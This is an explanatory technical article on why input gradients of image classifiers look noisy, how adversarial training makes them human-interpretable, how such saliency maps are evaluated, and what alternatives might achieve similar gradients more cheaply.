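# Obtaining human-interpretable input gradients without adversarial training

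## What is an input gradient, and why does it usually look like noise?

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number for each class. Its input gradient is the derivative of one of those numbers, or of some quantity computed from them, with respect to every pixel value. There is one derivative for each colour channel of each pixel, so the gradient has the same shape as the image and can be displayed as a picture. This picture, which usually shows the absolute values, is called a saliency map. Bright spots mark the pixels where a small change would change the output most. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) credits Simonyan and colleagues with introducing the saliency map in 2013 as a way to explain a network's decisions.

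The picture is usually unreadable. For a network trained in the ordinary way, it is mostly scattered dots, with at best a faint suggestion of the object. Adversarial training, which takes a lot of compute and is meant to make networks resistant to tampering, produces networks whose gradients often show a recognizable object. Whether a method that needs less compute can give the same result depends a good deal on where the noise comes from.

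### The gradient as a local approximation

Write the image as a list of pixel values x. The network's raw outputs, one per class, are its logits, z_1 to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

which are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, nearly always the cross-entropy −log p_y, where y is the true class. This is zero when the network gives the true class probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability goes to 0.

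Let f be any one of these quantities, and δ a small change to the image. The input gradient ∇f(x) is the first-order term of the Taylor expansion:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + δ·∇f(x).

The dot means: multiply each pixel's change by that pixel's derivative, and add up the results.

Take a toy network with two pixels and two classes, A and B:

z_A = 4·max(0, x_1 − x_2) + x_2, and z_B = x_2.

At the image (0.6, 0.5), the logit of A is 0.9 and its gradient is (4, −3). Raising the first pixel by 0.05 should therefore raise the logit by 0.2, to 1.1. This prediction is exact because the function is linear around that point. Lowering the first pixel by 0.2 should lower the logit to 0.1, but the true value is 0.5 because the step crosses the line x_1 = x_2, where the max function switches off. On the far side of that line, the gradient is (0, 1). A gradient describes the function only in a neighbourhood of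 the image, and the size of that neighbourhood can't be determined from the gradient alone.

### Logit gradients and loss gradients

People compute input gradients of different quantities, and the results can differ a lot. The logit gradient is the derivative of a single logit, usually that of the true or predicted class. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the target class's logit as the function to explain. Work on robustness more often uses the loss gradient. The two are related by a formula that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out in an equivalent form:

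∇loss = Σ_i (p_i − t_i)·∇z_i,

where the target t_i is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of all the logit gradients, and the weights are the network's errors. When the network is confident and right, every weight is near zero, and the loss gradient nearly vanishes however steep the logits are.

In the toy network, with A as the true class, p_A is about 0.60 and the loss gradient is about (−1.6, 1.6). Multiplying both logits by 20 leaves the network's decision on every image unchanged and makes the logit gradient 20 times larger, but it raises p_A to 0.9997 and shrinks the loss gradient about sixtyfold. Croce and Hein found the same effect in a published model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The model's loss gradient had rounded to exactly zero at almost every pixel, so an attack that follows the loss gradient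 failed and the model looked robust. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to show that it was not robust.

A similar effect may explain an odd result in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024). The paper measured the loss gradient of an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10,000 photographs from the ImageNet benchmark. The gradient's absolute values summed to 3,013 on average, but to only 0.030 for the 0.25 per cent of images that survived a gradient-following attack. A broader set of attacks, some of which need no gradient, made the network misclassify every image. The images that survived the first attack probably did so because the network classified them so confidently that there was almost no gradient to follow, not because it was robust on them.

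The logit gradient has the opposite weakness. Add the same function g(x) to every logit and the softmax cancels it, so that probabilities, loss and loss gradient all stay as they were, while every logit gradient changes by ∇g. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that a single logit gradient can have any structure whatever without a change in how the network classifies. The toy network contains such a term: x_2 appears in both logits, and deleting it turns the logit gradient of A from (4, −3) into (4, −4) with no effect on any prediction. (Loss gradients are not fully safe either. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that two models can have close loss values and very different loss gradients.)

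A third option is the gradient of the probability p_y. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) favours it over the logit gradient because it better captures the effect on one class output. Since the loss is −log p_y, the gradient of p_y equals the loss gradient multiplied by −p_y, so saliency maps made from the absolute values of the two gradients differ only in overall brightness.

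### Where the noise comes from

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the noise, but for a long time they hardly tested them. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) complained that researchers had built methods on causes that no one had rigorously verified. One explanation was that the scattered pixels really do matter to the network's decision. To test this, Kim and colleagues replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10×10 patch of random values, which held no information about the class, and trained a network on these images. The network's test accuracy hardly changed, but its gradient on the patch was consistently nonzero across test images.

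That gradient is correct in the strict sense that altering the patch does change the network's output. But this effect has nothing to do with the task, and training did not remove it. Kim and colleagues point out that the experiment does not show that all of the noise is of this kind.

Training leaves useless slopes in place because the loss depends on the network's outputs at the training images and does not directly constrain how the outputs change in directions in which those images never vary. Suppose the second of two pixels is 0 in every training image. Gradient descent changes the weight on that pixel in proportion to the pixel's value, so the weight never moves from its random starting value, and that value determines the input gradient at that pixel.

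Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, turn this into a theorem. Their network has one hidden layer of m neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the d pixels and replaces it by zero if it is negative (the ReLU function, the same max as in the toy network). The training images lie in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ of the d directions unused. Every update to a neuron's weights is a combination of training images, so it stays inside the subspace, and the part of the weights that points out of it keeps its initial random values. At an image that activates k of the neurons, the part of the output's gradient that points out of the subspace then has, with high probability, a length of at least

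√(kℓ / 2md).

With half the neurons active and half the directions unused, that is about 0.35, and it does not shrink with larger images or longer training. This part of the gradient is a sum of random vectors, so it should look random.

Real photographs lie fairly close to a flat subspace, but not exactly in one. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 directions account for 90 per cent of the variance in CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each. The images still vary a little in the remaining directions, so the corresponding weights in a real network do get some training. The proof covers neither that case nor deeper networks. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) describes the same mechanism and a remedy. Adding noise in the unused directions makes the corresponding weights trainable, but reduces accuracy somewhat.

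Another explanation is that the noise comes from the ReLU function. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders, as it did from (4, −3) to (0, 1) in the toy network. Deep networks have a huge number of pieces. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) took untrained networks that map one number to one number and plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the plot resembled a random walk, in which neighbouring values are close. With 24 layers, it was indistinguishable by eye from white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

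One explanation for why the gradient looks like noise comes from counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network on which every neuron is active. A typical input activates half the neurons in a layer, and only a quarter are active for both of two typical inputs, so each layer halves the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common. After L layers, the correlation between their gradients is 1/2^L, or about one in 17 million for 24 layers. In residual networks, where shortcuts carry each layer's input past it unchanged, the correlation falls far more slowly, roughly as 1/√L with the usual normalization.

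This result is solid, but it is about a slightly different question. It holds at initialization, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. It also describes how the gradient varies from one input to the next, whereas the noise in a saliency map is variation from one pixel to the next within a single image. Shattering is a reason to expect two nearly identical photographs to have different maps, and so to think that averaging maps might help, but it is a much weaker reason to expect any one map to be speckled. Residual networks, which are supposed to resist shattering, also have noisy maps.

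The best-demonstrated cause is that networks shrink the image as they process it, in steps that treat neighbouring pixels unequally. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which a 2×2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves over a 16×16 image in steps of two pixels, and its outputs are added up. Each pixel meets exactly one of the four weights, so the gradient is 1 at three pixels of every 2×2 block and −1 at the fourth. This regular grid is the same for every image. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 contain an extreme case, filters one pixel wide that move in steps of two. Only a quarter of the positions entering such a filter receive any gradient through it (*Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, 2023).

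Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, sends the whole gradient back to that value's position. Muzellec and colleagues measured how much of the gradient's power lies in fine detail at each layer of a ResNet-50 and found that this share rose sharply at every max-pooling step. An untrained copy showed the same trend, so the architecture is responsible rather than training. Average-pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over the window, reduced the effect.

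They then filtered the fine detail out of the gradient. The filtered version predicted the network's response to small changes almost as well as the original. It also did better on a standard score for explanations. This score is high when the class probability rises quickly as a map's top-ranked pixels are added to a blurred or blank image, and falls quickly as they are removed from the original image. For the plain gradient of a ResNet-50, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.28, though they had chosen the cut-off frequency to maximize this score on other images. Vision transformers, which have no max-pooling, gained less.

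Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the loss gradients of ordinarily and adversarially trained models with the same architecture. The ordinary models' gradients looked like noise, while the adversarially trained models' gradients resembled the image. For the ResNet-50, the sum of the gradient's absolute values averaged 3,013 with ordinary training and 56.82 with adversarial training. Both versions have the same strides, pooling and ReLU functions, so those components alone cannot make a gradient unreadable. ReLU kinks aren't necessary for a large gradient either, since an ordinarily trained Swin Transformer, whose activation functions are smooth, averaged 3,892. The main cause is therefore most likely the slopes that ordinary training never constrains, with grid artifacts adding to the noise. The evidence for this is indirect, because the theorem covers only shallow networks.

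### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training image by the worst version of it within reach. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over training images, of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ).

The inner maximum finds the attack, which is the change δ that raises the loss most while staying within a radius ε. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. The size of δ is usually measured as the largest change to any single pixel, and a common radius for ImageNet is 4/255, or four steps on a 256-level brightness scale.

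Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, increases the loss here. Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount η in the direction given by the sign of its loss gradient, then projects the result back into the permitted region by clipping any pixel that is too far from its original value.

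This example returns to the toy network at (0.6, 0.5), with true class A, a radius of 0.05 and a step of 0.04. The loss gradient is (−1.6, 1.6), so its signs are (−1, +1) and the first step leads to (0.56, 0.54). This lowers the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.52 and raises the loss from 0.51 to 0.65. A second step in the same direction would lead to (0.52, 0.58), which is outside the radius, so clipping moves the point back to (0.55, 0.55). The two logits are equal there, so the network gives A and B the same probability. Training would then adjust the weights to lower the loss at that point and repeat the process with the next batch of images.

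PGD-k means k such steps. Each step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Updating the weights takes another two passes, so PGD-3 training needs eight passes per batch, compared with two for ordinary training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 2.9 seconds per batch for PGD-3 training on a Swin Transformer and 0.75 seconds for ordinary training.

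The drawbacks of adversarial training are the reason to look for other methods. One can leave the network unchanged and alter only the explanation, for instance by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. One can also change the backward pass so that the gradient no longer reproduces every kink and grid pattern. A denoising network can clean the input before it reaches the classifier. Adding random noise to the training images gives the network examples that vary in directions clean photographs don't. An extra loss term can penalize gradients for being large, changing quickly or not resembling an image. Or the network can be built from layers whose slopes have a fixed upper limit, regardless of training.

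## What do adversarially trained gradients offer, and how is that measured?

Researchers designed adversarial training to defend against attacks, and its readable gradients were unexpected. Those gradients are now the usual standard for methods that need less computation. Gradients should be readable, faithful and stable, which are separate requirements. Readability is how easily a person can recognize the object, or features of its class, in the gradient. Faithfulness is how well the gradient shows what the network uses. Stability is how little the gradient changes when the image changes slightly. Adversarially trained networks have much more readable gradients than ordinary networks, and probably more faithful ones, but the evidence on stability is mixed.

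### Making images by following the gradient

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet with a few broad classes such as dogs, birds and fish. They plotted the loss gradient, and for the colour photographs they only clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest. The adversarially trained networks' gradients followed the edges and other visible features of the objects, while the ordinary networks' gradients had no visible pattern.

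They also ran PGD on test images with a much larger radius than the one used in training. The result for an ordinary network looked like the original photograph with added noise. The result for an adversarially trained network often looked like a member of another class, and blending gradually from the original to the result produced plausible intermediate images. This is stronger evidence than a single readable gradient, because a gradient that only traced the outlines already in the photograph would also be readable, but following it probably wouldn't turn the object into a different one.

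A year later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, made this into a way of producing images. To get an image of class y, they drew a blurry starting image x_0 from a normal distribution that they had fitted to the training images of that class. They then looked for

x = arg min over ‖x′ − x_0‖ ≤ ε of loss(x′, y).

This is PGD in the opposite direction, with each step lowering the loss for a chosen class. The ImageNet experiments used 60 steps of length 1 and allowed an image to change by up to 40 in Euclidean distance over all pixels. The training radius was 3 by the same measure.

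The resulting images were recognizable as the chosen classes, but two standard scores for generated images gave conflicting measures of their quality. The Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier is confident about each image and finds many classes among them, was 259 for ImageNet, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then the leading image generator. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images, was 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too and so inflate any score that depends on a classifier's confidence. The distance is therefore the better guide, and the images did much worse than BigGAN's on it.

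The ImageNet network that produced these pictures classified only 45 per cent of photographs correctly, so readable gradients don't require an accurate classifier. They can also reveal a classifier's flaws. Following the gradient of one network, trained only to tell horses from zebras, did not turn zebras into plausible horses, but the failed edits were useful as an explanation because they suggested that the network associated horses with blue sky.

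The effect also appears in segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. In *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Sandoval-Segura (2022) adversarially trained such networks and used their gradients to fill in missing parts of photographs plausibly. He lacked the resources to finish the training, and his best adversarially trained network scored 32.2 on the standard overlap measure for unmodified photographs, against 60.5 for an ordinary one.

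### Measuring readability

Tsipras and colleagues judged their gradients by eye. This is enough to distinguish a gradient that looks like noise from one that looks like a dog, but not to rank two methods whose gradients both look like dogs.

One measure that takes little compute is the correlation between the gradient's absolute values and an edge map of the photograph, which a simple filter produces by marking sharp changes in brightness. This measure captures a real property of adversarially trained networks, whose gradients concentrate on edges. But the edge map itself would get the highest possible score, and computing it doesn't involve a network.

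Another measure compares a network's saliency maps with human ones. In the ClickMe project, players of an online game marked the parts of a photograph that they found most useful for recognizing the object. Researchers compute the correlation between these marks and the network's map, as studies of 1-Lipschitz networks have done. A high score means that the map highlights what people would look at. However, if the network relies on the background, an accurate map gets a low score.

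A third approach uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise from images. It estimates the score, ∇ log p(x), where p is the probability density of natural images. The score gives the direction in which to change the pixels to make the image more probable. If a classifier's gradient resembles the score, the classifier has learned some of the structure of natural images. Comparing the two pixel by pixel would be too strict, so researchers use LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). LPIPS passes both pictures through a trained network and measures the distance between the network's internal activations, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Lower values mean more similar pictures. One drawback is that people made those judgements about photographs rather than gradients.

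Targeted gradient ascent, as used by Santurkar and colleagues, is the most demanding measure because it depends on the gradient at dozens of successive images, most of which are not natural photographs. A method that makes the gradient interpretable only at natural photographs would probably fail this test.

### Measuring faithfulness

The most direct tests of faithfulness delete pixels, as did part of the score that Muzellec and colleagues used: without the top-ranked pixels, the network's output should fall quickly. muFidelity is a version that uses random sets of pixels. For each set S, it compares the sum of the map's values φ_i over S with the drop in the output when a neutral value replaces those pixels:

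muFidelity = correlation, over many sets S, between Σ_{i in S} φ_i and f(x) − f(x without S).

Deletion tests are a poor match for gradients, because deleting a pixel is a large change and a gradient describes the effect of small ones. In the toy network of the previous section, the gradient of A's logit at the image (0.6, 0.5) is (4, −3), so the first pixel ranks higher. But setting the first pixel to zero lowers the logit by only 0.4, from 0.9 to 0.5, because the max function switches off before the pixel reaches zero. Setting the second pixel to zero raises the logit by 1.5. This gradient would score poorly on a deletion test for ranking the pixels in the wrong order, although it is exactly right about small changes.

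Deleting pixels also creates images unlike any in the training set, so the network's output may fall because the image is strange rather than because it has lost information. The ROAD (remove and debias) test reduces this problem by filling each deleted pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the more basic requirement that a map explaining a network must change when the network does. They took a trained Inception v3 network, replaced its weights with random values one block at a time from the output downwards, and compared the map at each stage with the original. As a second check, they trained smaller networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95 per cent of those labels, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

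The plain logit gradient changed a lot in both checks, so it passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, gave almost the same map however many blocks had random weights. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the image. Its result was hard to judge, because a bird was still visible in its map after several blocks had random weights, although the signs of the values were no longer related to the original ones. The bird stayed visible because the multiplication puts the image itself into the map.

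Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector's output closely resembles some saliency maps, and they explained why for a small network that applies one 3×3 filter, passes the results through ReLUs and sums them. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. That pattern is constant in uniform areas and changes at edges, so even a random filter produces outlines. A map full of clean edges may therefore reveal little about what a network has learned, which is a reason to distrust edge correlation as a measure of anything beyond readability.

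Whether guided backpropagation passes the sanity check is disputed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images built to contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave a clearly different map for a random network, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. The result depends on the images as well as the method, because when a photograph shows one large object, an informative map and an uninformative one may both outline it.

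Passing these checks doesn't prove much, in any case. The noisy gradient of an ordinary network passes them. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, devised a test that it can fail. They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of the predicted class's logit gradient and made two altered copies of the dataset. One copy kept only the top k per cent of pixels in each image, with zeros elsewhere, and the other kept only the bottom k per cent. They trained a new network on each copy and took the difference in test accuracy:

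DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%.

A random ranking gives zero on average. A negative value means the pixels with small gradients contain more information about the class than those with large ones. The new networks train on images with missing pixels, so such images no longer differ from their training data. However, this takes a lot of computation. With eleven values of k and five repetitions, Shah and colleagues trained roughly a hundred new networks for every network tested.

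For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever k was below 40 per cent, meaning that keeping the pixels the gradient ranked highest was worse than keeping those it ranked lowest. For ordinary networks without convolutions, DiffROAR was positive on photographs of house numbers, but the gradient's rankings were no better than chance on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. For adversarially trained networks, DiffROAR was positive on all four datasets at every k below 100 per cent, and it increased with the training radius. Repeating the test with the loss gradient led to the same conclusions.

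One weakness of DiffROAR is that it measures how useful the pixels are to a new network, not how much the original network relied on them. Shah and colleagues therefore also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image determined the class. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines. The digit is on top in half of the images. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so both relied on the digit. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' highlighted only the digit.

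When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary gradients also highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues conclude that the gradient at one image also shows where the evidence lies in other images, which they call feature leakage. They prove a version of this for a very wide network with one hidden layer. Suppose an image has ten positions, and the signal can appear in any of the first five. Then there is a maximum-margin classifier whose loss gradient has the same length at all five, wherever the signal actually is, and is zero at the other five. In an experiment on the same data, an adversarially trained network's gradient clearly highlighted the position that held the signal.

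Leakage differs from the leftover random slopes of the previous section because training creates it. The derivative is still correct, since drawing strokes of a digit on the pattern block would presumably change an ordinary network's output. The gradient misleads only people who read it as a list of the pixels behind a particular decision, but most people read saliency maps that way. On that reading, adversarially trained gradients are more faithful, but to the adversarially trained network. An ordinary network for the same task may use different features.

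### Measuring stability

A common test of stability adds random noise to the image, weak enough that the predicted class stays the same, and compares the saliency maps before and after. The comparison uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. Relative Output Stability (ROS) also takes into account how much the network's outputs changed:

ROS = max over x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max(‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, c).

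Here φ is the map, z the list of logits, c a small constant that prevents division by zero, and x′ any nearby image with the same predicted class. Division by φ(x) is pixel by pixel. Lower values are better, because a high value means the map changed a lot while the logits hardly changed.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, applied both tests to ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with an extra blurring block. The block applies a 3×3 Gaussian blur to each feature map (a grid of intermediate values inside the network), recombines the blurred maps with learned weights and adds the result to the originals. They placed it after the first convolutional or residual block, where it worked best.

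Their argument for the blur starts from a network with a single layer, f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth activation function. Its gradient is H′(w·x)·w. Between two nearby images x and x′, the gradient can therefore change by at most

max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖,

so lower curvature means more stable gradients. As a guide to real saliency maps, this is rather thin. In this model, the gradient is always a multiple of w, so the picture never changes except in brightness, whereas in deep networks the pattern itself changes. Whether the blur helps is thus an experimental question.

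The table gives their results for the plain logit gradient. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The Gini index measures sparsity and is 0 if all pixels have equal values and close to 1 if a single pixel has all the weight. Higher ROAD values mean that deleting the top-ranked pixels did more damage, which is a sign of faithfulness.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
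|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Clean accuracy (%) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| | Robust accuracy (%) | 9.5 | 67.7 | 66.8 |
| | Gini | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | ROS (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | ROAD | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| | Robust accuracy (%) | 4.8 | 54.3 | 53.9 |
| | Gini | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | ROS (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
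| | ROAD | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Clean accuracy (%) | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| | Robust accuracy (%) | 1.6 | 12.2 | 13.5 |
| | Gini | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | ROS (lower is better) | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | ROAD | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, especially on the two sets of small images. Sparsity alone is weak evidence that a map is good, since a map with one bright dot in a random place would have a Gini index near 1. The ROAD values barely changed, which fits poorly with the large differences that Shah and colleagues found. However, ROAD and DiffROAR measure different things, and deletion is a crude test for a gradient.

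The two stability tests gave opposite results. On all three datasets, random noise changed the adversarially trained networks' maps less than it changed the ordinary networks' maps. By ROS, however, the adversarially trained networks' maps were less stable. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a real trade-off, in which the explanation can change even when the network's output hardly does.

There are two reasons to doubt that. First, ROS depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all logits by 20 changes neither the decisions nor the relative changes in the map, but it makes the denominator 20 times larger and so divides ROS by 20. Adversarial training makes a network's outputs change less near each image, which should shrink the denominator and raise ROS even if the maps are no less stable. Second, ROS divides each pixel's change by its original value, which gives enormous weight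 to pixels that started close to zero, and a sparse map has many of those. The similarity test has neither problem, so adversarially trained gradients are probably more stable.

The blur improved ROS clearly on Fashion-MNIST, moderately on ImageNette and hardly at all on CIFAR-10. It also improved similarity under noise. Replacing the Gaussian blur with a plain average or a median over each 3×3 window gave ROS values of 2.52 and 2.55 on ImageNette, better than the ordinary network's 2.74. Bhusal and colleagues put the blur only into adversarially trained networks, so their results don't show whether blurring the feature maps of an ordinary network, which would take less computation than adversarial training, would make its gradients readable.

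They also asked 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision to each rate saliency maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students saw one map per image from each of the three kinds of network, in random order and without being told which was which. They rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Sufficiency averaged 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 for those with blur. Trust averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. At the end, the students saw the three maps for an image side by side and chose the most comprehensible. They chose maps from the blurred networks 58 per cent of the time, from the adversarially trained ones 27 per cent and from the ordinary ones 15 per cent. Some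 students described the maps of the adversarially trained networks without blur as sharper but incomplete.

This is good evidence about readability, and it shows that adversarial training alone doesn't give the most readable maps. Even the best averages were only a little above the middle of the scale. The trust ratings are harder to interpret because the participants did not have to use the maps for anything, such as predicting when the network would be wrong. Adebayo and colleagues had also already warned that a map from a network trained on random labels can look convincing.

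### The cost of adversarial training

PGD-3 training, which uses eight network passes per batch, takes about 3.9 times as long as ordinary training on a Swin Transformer. PGD-k takes 2k + 2 passes, so the seven-step training of Santurkar and colleagues takes 16, and the 40-step training that Bhusal and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 takes 82. According to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, a full ImageNet training run for Swin-B, the base-size Swin Transformer, takes about a week on eight V100 graphics processors, even starting from a pretrained network.

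Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. With the leading ImageNet training recipe in 2024, Swin-B's clean accuracy fell from 84.2 to 77.2 per cent, while its robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255 was 56.1 per cent. An older adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 64.0 per cent, compared with 76.4 per cent for the ordinary version. Newer architectures and recipes have made the drop smaller, but it is still substantial.

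Tsipras and colleagues offer a small model to explain the loss. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time, and d faint features are each random with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is tiny. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any one faint feature is nearly useless, but their average gives the right label more than 99 per cent of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η = 0.06 can reverse that average. They prove that, against this attacker, a classifier with an error rate of δ on clean data has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so one that is 99 per cent accurate on clean data has a robust accuracy of at most 19 per cent. Adversarial training leads to a classifier that uses the strong feature and is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without an attack.

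The classifiers in this model are linear, so their gradients are their weights. The accurate classifier's gradient is spread over 10,000 faint features, while the robust classifier's is concentrated on one strong feature. If photographs behave similarly, the loss of accuracy and the gain in readability have the same cause, and any other method that makes gradients more readable by making the network ignore faint features will also lose some accuracy.

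The amount of accuracy lost to adversarial training depends on the radius. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 with four different radii. Clean accuracy was 90.9 per cent for an ordinary network, within 0.1 points of that for radii of 1/255 and 2/255, 89.8 per cent for 4/255 and 87.3 per cent for 8/255. Robustness depended heavily on the radius. Against an attack of 8/255, the network trained with the smallest radius was right 4.5 per cent of the time and the one trained with the largest was right 47.4 per cent of the time. But the gradients looked like the object at every radius. Large attacks on these networks turned a cat into a dog and a frog into a deer, as they had for the more robust networks of Tsipras and colleagues.

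Other results in the same paper suggest that a small radius is sometimes better. Aggarwal and colleagues used bird-species classifiers to locate the bird in a photograph. Given the species, the ordinary network produced a box that overlapped sufficiently with the true one in 60 per cent of cases. A network with a training radius of 0.5 succeeded in 78 per cent and lost 2.4 points of classification accuracy. With a radius of 2, the success rate fell to 70 per cent and the loss of accuracy grew to 11 points. *MAGIC* (2022) later applied the idea to image synthesis, using a "quasi-robust" classifier, which has a small training radius and keeps its high accuracy.

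Bhusal and colleagues' ImageNette result seems to contradict this, since their model lost 25 points of accuracy with a radius of only 1/255. The drop probably has more to do with their set-up than with the radius. Each attack step was twice as long as the radius, so the attack could only jump between extremes. The older ResNet-50 lost about 12 points on the full thousand-class ImageNet and withstood attacks four times as large on 35 per cent of images.

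Aggarwal and colleagues trained some networks with PGD and others with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single attack step, and found similar results for locating objects and transferring to new datasets. Single-step training takes 4 passes per batch, twice as many as ordinary training and one fewer than a penalty on the gradient's size, but it fails unless each attack starts from a randomly perturbed image. A fair comparison for an alternative method is single-step adversarial training with a small radius, which may reduce accuracy very little, because comparing the method only with PGD-3 at 4/255 makes it look better than it is.

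Adversarial training with a very small radius makes gradients readable, but its other benefits are less certain. Aggarwal and colleagues judged the gradients by eye and did not test their faithfulness or stability. Shah and colleagues found that DiffROAR values grew with the training radius on every dataset, so a network trained with a very small radius may well have readable gradients that are less faithful than those of a fully robust network.

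## Why might other methods produce the same gradients?

The adversarial training objective has no term for how gradients look, so readable gradients may be a by-product of a more general effect on the network. If so, other training methods with the same effect should produce them too. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose off-manifold robustness as a candidate. Natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. A network is off-manifold robust if its output changes less when an image moves off this surface than when it moves along it. They prove that this is equivalent to having a gradient that lies along the surface, and they observed off-manifold robustness in networks trained in several different ways. Their evidence that robust training leads to off-manifold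 robustness is experimental and not covered by their proofs.

### A two-pixel example

Take two training images with two pixels each, (1, 0) with label 1 and (−1, 0) with label −1. The first pixel determines the label and the second is always 0, so the manifold is the horizontal axis. The model is linear, f(x) = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2, and its input gradient is (w_1, w_2) at every image. Suppose that training starts from the weights (1, 3) and lowers the average squared error, which works out as

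(w_1 − 1)².

The second weight doesn't appear in this expression. The error is already zero, so training changes nothing and the gradient stays at (1, 3). Its squared length is 1² + 3² = 10, and 90 per cent of that comes from the off-manifold direction. In a saliency map, the useless pixel would be three times as bright as the informative one.

Now add a penalty on the weights, so that training minimizes

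(w_1 − 1)² + 0.1·(w_1² + w_2²).

The minimum is at w_1 = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 and w_2 = 0. The penalty removes the second weight because this doesn't raise the error, but it shrinks the first by only 9 per cent because shrinking that weight does raise the error. In a linear model the weights are the input gradient, so penalising the weights also penalises the size of the gradient.

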